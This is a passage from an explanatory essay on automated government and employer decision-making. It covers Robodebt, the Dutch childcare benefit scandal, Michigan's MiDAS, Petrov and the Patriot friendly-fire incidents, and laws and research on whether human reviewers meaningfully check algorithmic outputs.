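Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office recorded what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The program divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she receives benefits. Her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The program would therefore count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate that she owed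 money back.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits have no steady income.

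The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this had happened. Compliance officers had previously examined each file, spoken to the recipient and asked employers for information. According to the report, Robodebt was meant to handle most cases entirely online, preferably without staff. Recipients had to explain discrepancies going back up to five years. If they did not, the program raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

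As early as January 2017, a welfare officer reported that colleagues were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department's own pilot had indicated that about 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Senior officials measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved, so the warnings had little effect. When the Ombudsman investigated, the two departments involved concealed information.

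The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them under the scheme. The government promised to cancel the debts based on averaged income and refund what it had collected. It paid A$112 million in a first settlement, and the court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

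### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a machine learning model that the Dutch tax authority used to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this risk classification model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. The authority used it from 2013 until July 2020 and stopped after a report by the consultancy KPMG.

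A high score sent the application to an official for manual review and did not itself take away anyone's benefit. But Amnesty International reports that the official received no explanation of the score. An official who knows only that the computer flagged an application will probably search until they find something wrong.

People were mainly responsible for what happened next. The tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, so parents could lose the whole benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

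The model's share of the blame is hard to determine, because investigators also picked out families in other ways, such as by suspecting everyone who used a particular childminding agency. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores went to households with incomes below €20,000. Judging that figure would require knowing how many applicants had incomes that low and how often their applications were wrong.

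The data protection authority found that the tax office did not need data on second nationality to assess applications, and should have deleted it by January 2014. The office still held some of the data in May 2018, according to the fines database Enforcement Tracker, and the authority fined it €2.75 million.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which was separate from the risk model and covered more than childcare benefit. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that it listed 270,000 people and that many were wrongly labelled as fraudsters over more than six years. According to Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022), people on the list could be refused rent or childcare benefit, and their requests to repay a debt in instalments could be rejected automatically. When an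 investigation found no fraud, officials often failed to record this, so the suspicion remained. One mistaken entry could therefore affect several decisions about the same person, much as an error in a model shared by several lenders could.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. The system looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and other records. Claimants who later sued alleged that it also spread earnings evenly over three months, the same error as Robodebt's. They also alleged that it sent them an online questionnaire and could treat a failure to answer within ten days as evidence of fraud.

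Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained indicate that Michigan's automated unemployment claims system had a major fault in importing data, so it often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. In 2014 the agency also failed to give proper notice to many of the accused, who missed the deadline to appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

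The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud determinations were wrong, which means at least 20,000 people were falsely accused. The state auditor had already found that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone could have exaggerated the error rate.

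For almost two years no one had to check a fraud finding before the agency sent it out. Staff began reviewing the findings shortly before the auditor's critical report, according to a Guardian article that Boing Boing (2016) quotes. A fuller state review, which IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018, found errors in 85% of the findings the system made alone and 44% of those with some human involvement. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that human involvement helped but was far from enough, since reviewers working from the same faulty data can catch only some of the errors.

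### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the warnings.

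Petrov gave his reasons in interviews many years later. An American first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust a system that had been rushed into service. He also said that he had been far from certain. Others would still have had to decide on a launch after his report, but it came at a tense time and the leadership would have had only minutes to decide.

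Twenty years later, American Patriot missile crews trusted their system when it was wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

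The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. They also lacked some of their communications equipment, which made it harder to check with others. The system did not receive the signal that should have identified the plane as friendly, probably because of an electrical fault on the plane.

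According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With such a low base rate of missiles and so many friendly planes in the sky, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The crews had instead trained for attacks in which many missiles arrive at once and hesitation is the main danger.

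Petrov differed from the Patriot crews in more than scepticism. He had information independent of the satellites, including an idea of what a real attack would look like and a second system that showed nothing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check the computer's classification against and less time to think. A benefits officer who sees only a fraud score also has little to check it against, but usually has more than a minute to decide.

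When the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, they believed it was descending towards them, although their system's data correctly showed it climbing. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Petrov's case that people should distrust machines.

### The case for a single system

Defenders of automation can reply that scattered human errors are also numerous and much harder to see. In the lending example, the ten independent lenders made as many wrongful refusals as the shared model, but those refusals were spread across about 401,000 people. Most of these people were refused only once and would never have suspected a pattern, and no inquiry would follow because there would be no single fault to find.

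A mistaken instruction to staff can cause large, repeated errors, just as a fraud-detection algorithm can. During the pandemic, the agency behind MiDAS used eligibility guidelines that it had no authority to use. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the agency paid over 347,000 people whom it later judged ineligible.

Automated selection can also work well. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) examined two models that choose tax returns for an inspector to check. The share of selected returns with errors rose from 17% to 34%, mostly because of a fairly simple model for VAT refunds, so inspectors who check the same number of returns as before bother fewer honest taxpayers. The same tax authority ran the childcare model, where similar methods had very different consequences. A parent could lose a home after being wrongly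 selected, whereas a business with a wrongly selected VAT return probably loses some time.

The strongest part of the reply is that someone can audit a single system and correct it once. Changing the target of the American health score removed most of its measured bias without retraining thousands of doctors. The Australian government could identify all the debts that rested on averaging alone and withdraw them together. If individual officials had made the same mistakes for many different reasons, the government would have had to reopen every file.

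But correcting a rule doesn't undo its past effects. Australia also has a separate group of unlawful welfare debts, worth A$4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). A court has approved a better way to calculate them, but the department now has to recalculate all the debts, including the 91% by value that people have already repaid.

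An audit also depends on someone being willing to carry it out. Robodebt's managers had the information they needed from the pilot before most of the harm occurred, but it took more than four years and a court case to stop the scheme. The Dutch model ran for about seven years. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and creating or expanding a body to audit them. These measures would make the advantage of a single system depend less on the honesty of the people who run it.

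These inquiries show how harm happens, but not how often. Three failures this bad would mean a rate of 0.3% if 1,000 public agencies run comparable systems, but 30% if only ten do. Nobody has a full list of such systems, and some failures may never prompt an inquiry because each victim loses only a little or doesn't know that a computer was involved.

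## What laws and the public ask of human reviewers

Lawmakers who distrust automated decisions usually respond by requiring a person to take part. In 1978 France barred its courts from judging anyone's conduct on the basis of an automated profile. Newer laws cover many more decisions, but each has to define how much a machine can contribute before the law applies:

| Rule | When it applies | Main requirement | Status in October 2026 |
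|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A serious decision rests "solely" on automated processing | Ban with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A serious decision has no "meaningful human involvement" | Mostly allowed, but the person can ask for human intervention | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The law classes the system as high-risk | People must be able to oversee and override the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
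| California's SB 947, section 1522(b) | An employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss someone | No sole reliance, and a person must corroborate the output | Applies from July 2027 |

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* summarises Article 22 as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

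European regulators said in guidance from 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve every output. They require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted the facts in the applicant's score because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

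The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no way to find out the reason, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it. Under the ruling, the duties in Article 22 fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

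This test depends on how much the score influences the result, so a lender cannot avoid it just by having an employee sign the refusal. But the court did not set a threshold for drawing strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores presumably draws strongly on them, while one that refuses 60 may not. If the same test applied in Dane County, the judge would probably count as the decision-maker, because the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases even with the printout.

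Britain has moved towards allowing automated decisions and letting people challenge them afterwards. Under the 2025 Act, an organisation can make most serious decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Relying on people to challenge decisions may suit those who know that a decision is wrong and have the energy to object, but Robodebt showed that many people lack that knowledge or energy.

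### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by how they are used. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

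Awareness does little to prevent automation bias. The students in the flight task knew that their aid was imperfect and still missed what their gauges showed. The power to reverse an output is more useful, but it helps only if the overseer can recognise a bad one. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the Act also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

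The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Until these duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main general EU rule on human involvement in these decisions.

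### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. He had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because of its "unfocused notification requirements", according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025). The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the 2025 bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The new law bars employers from using automated systems to infer a worker's protected status, such as race, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. But its rules on human review cover only the discipline and dismissal of employees.

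The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use output that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee then gets a written notice naming a human contact and can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

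The law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, but also with the same data that produced the output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for 14 late arrivals, and a faulty clock recorded all 14. A manager who checks the recommendation against the clock's records will confirm it. Michigan's fraud reviewers had the same problem when they worked from faulty data.

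The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", and *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts litigation over the term. An employer could avoid the notice by describing the software as one factor among several. But if someone challenges a dismissal and shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep records of what the reviewer did. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court can also award damages.

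Newsom signed a similar rule for medicine on the same day. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of these approaches rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes, which research suggests people do badly. He also argues that they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because having a reviewer makes the systems appear safe.

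A Wisconsin case shows how this second fault can arise. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, although the defendant could not examine how the company calculated them. The court allowed this partly because the judge kept discretion over the sentence. It required written warnings about the tool's limits, but it had no evidence that such warnings help judges use the scores better.

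Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the proposal and reject it. Requiring this evidence could delay useful systems, because a new tool has no record in the field, but an agency could gather the evidence in a small trial.

People may still be able to oversee machines under some conditions. Allegheny County's call workers, who had their own sources of information, seem to have resisted many wrong scores. This example still supports Green's proposal, because an agency could cite such conditions as a reason to expect its reviewers to do well. Under a law that simply requires a reviewer, someone approving a long queue of scores counts as just as good a safeguard as Allegheny's workers.

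### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her 2019 paper, in which the human "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions.

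In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American crash investigators blamed her inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and that the car's software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

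Vasquez was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her a job in which almost nothing happened for hours and a lapse of a few seconds could be fatal. Punishing her doesn't change that job. A benefits officer who approves hundreds of scores a week is in a similar position, although the harm from a mistake may take much longer to appear.

California's law reduces this risk slightly by making the employer pay the penalty rather than the reviewer. It can't stop the employer from blaming the reviewer internally.

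### What a reviewer offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept most of Green's evidence and still want a person involved. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer people on welfare a hearing before ending their payments. The hearing had to let recipients speak in person, because many could not write well enough to argue their case on paper. An impartial official also had to give reasons for the decision.

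Such a hearing can correct facts, and it also treats the recipient as someone entitled to an answer. Ji complains that research on human oversight concentrates on whether the professional judges well and neglects whether the affected person has a chance to understand and question the decision. A reviewer could provide that chance without making predictions more accurate.

In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, people thought a procedure for setting their work targets was fairer if they could give their opinion, even when the experimenter asked for it after setting the targets. Being heard evidently matters to people even when it can't change the result. But this means an agency could use hearings that have no effect on its decisions to make people accept bad ones.

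Giving reasons doesn't always require a human reviewer. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. But considering her reply or making an exception requires someone who can change the result. An official with that power can answer for the decision, while one without it is a moral crumple zone, blamed for a result they couldn't control.

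This defence therefore supports a reviewer who meets the person or reads their objections, but gives little support to one who approves outputs without hearing from them. The GDPR's right to express a view is close to what the defence requires. Article 14 concerns overseers who may never have contact with the person affected, and SB 947 gives the person someone to contact but no hearing before the dismissal.

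### Sign-off on weapons

The US government and the AI company Anthropic had the same disagreement about human control in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might eventually be needed for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The department said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not dictate which lawful operations the military could carry out. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

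Neither position specifies how much control a person would have. The Defense Department's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that someone must approve each strike. Even if someone does, AI can reduce the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds, according to The Straits Times' article. A rule that requires only human approval would allow an officer to spend 20 minutes on each of 24 targets in an eight-hour shift, or 30 seconds on each of 960 if the system proposed that many. Thirty seconds is about half the time that the Patriot crew had before it shot down the British jet.

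### Whom people want to decide

Survey results depend on the options offered. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten scenarios, most involving serious risks. A strong majority chose the human in every country. Telling people about the human's expertise raised that majority by only three percentage points.

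eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* reports a Quinnipiac poll that asked Americans about a hypothetical AI that was better than humans at reading medical scans. Most (81%) wanted both the AI and a human, while 14% wanted a human alone and 3% wanted the AI alone. The article also describes a medical study from April 2026 in which 62.8% most trusted the doctor's expertise alone, perhaps because they were not told that the AI was more accurate. Another 26.7% preferred a doctor to diagnose first and use AI as a second opinion, and 7.8% wanted the AI to go first.

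Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy for *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*. In one question, respondents imagined being falsely accused of a crime and chose who should try them. The options included a judge, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and a panel of judges using such an AI. Other questions dealt with a job interview and a mortgage. Milella and Cabitza report that mixed arrangements, such as judges with AI support, were a preferred model, but they don't give the percentages, so readers can't tell how large the preference was or whether it held in all the scenarios.

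People who chose a mixed arrangement for the criminal trial trusted automation slightly more than those who chose humans alone, but the choice accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. The sample limits what the survey can show about the public. Milella and Cabitza recruited computer science students and asked them to pass the questionnaire on, so more than 60% of the respondents were under 26. They finished collecting answers in January 2024, before most people had much experience of AI at work.

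A preference for "both" also leaves open whose decision should stand when the judge and the AI disagree. The survey asked a version of this question about an AI that is consistently more accurate than the average expert. Respondents could say that the human should always have the last word, or should have it only with solid evidence that the AI was wrong. Courts would work very differently under these two rules, but Milella and Cabitza don't report how many people gave each answer.

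Stated preferences may not predict what people do. In 2023 Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu found that people who said they preferred human advice did not necessarily use it more. Practical considerations can also matter more than who decides. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a study in which people tended to choose whichever decision-maker was cheaper, faster and more accurate. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy mattered most in a survey on medical AI, although a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit.

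People may not be happier with the decision-maker they choose. Wolfgang Luhan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which a human or an algorithm redistributed participants' earnings. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you* reports that 64% chose the algorithm, yet participants were happier with the decisions that humans made. A legislature can use surveys to learn which arrangements people would accept as legitimate, but not which would treat them best.

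### Conditions for real review

Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a person is present but can't examine anything properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four requirements that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (they must not be exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly.

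Time is probably the easiest of these conditions to check. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make or to concentrate on borderline marks. An agency short of staff could also review selectively, but it would have to admit that nobody had really reviewed the other cases.

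Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine, such as the original documents or the person's own account. An explanation of the output is a poor substitute, especially if, as Spatola notes, using it takes more effort than doing the task unaided.

Reviewers' formal authority to refuse an output may be of little use if every refusal requires a supervisor's signature or counts against a productivity target. Spatola therefore asks agencies to ensure that reviewers can use their right to override in practice. One test is whether overriding an output takes longer, or carries more personal risk, than accepting it.

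Neither Article 14 nor SB 947 sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to publish how often reviewers overturn a system's outputs. A record of these decisions would at least reveal an office that never overturns anything, but the rate alone can't show whether reviewers are doing well. If they overturn 1% of outputs, it may be because the outputs rarely need correcting or because the reviewers aren't checking them carefully.

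Spatola recommends testing whether reviewers still notice failures after long exposure to a system. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays their screeners watch. A benefits office could add 50 fictitious files with known errors to a year's caseload. If two offices both overturn 1% of real cases, but one catches 40 of the planted errors and the other catches five, only the first has good evidence that its reviewers are checking the files.
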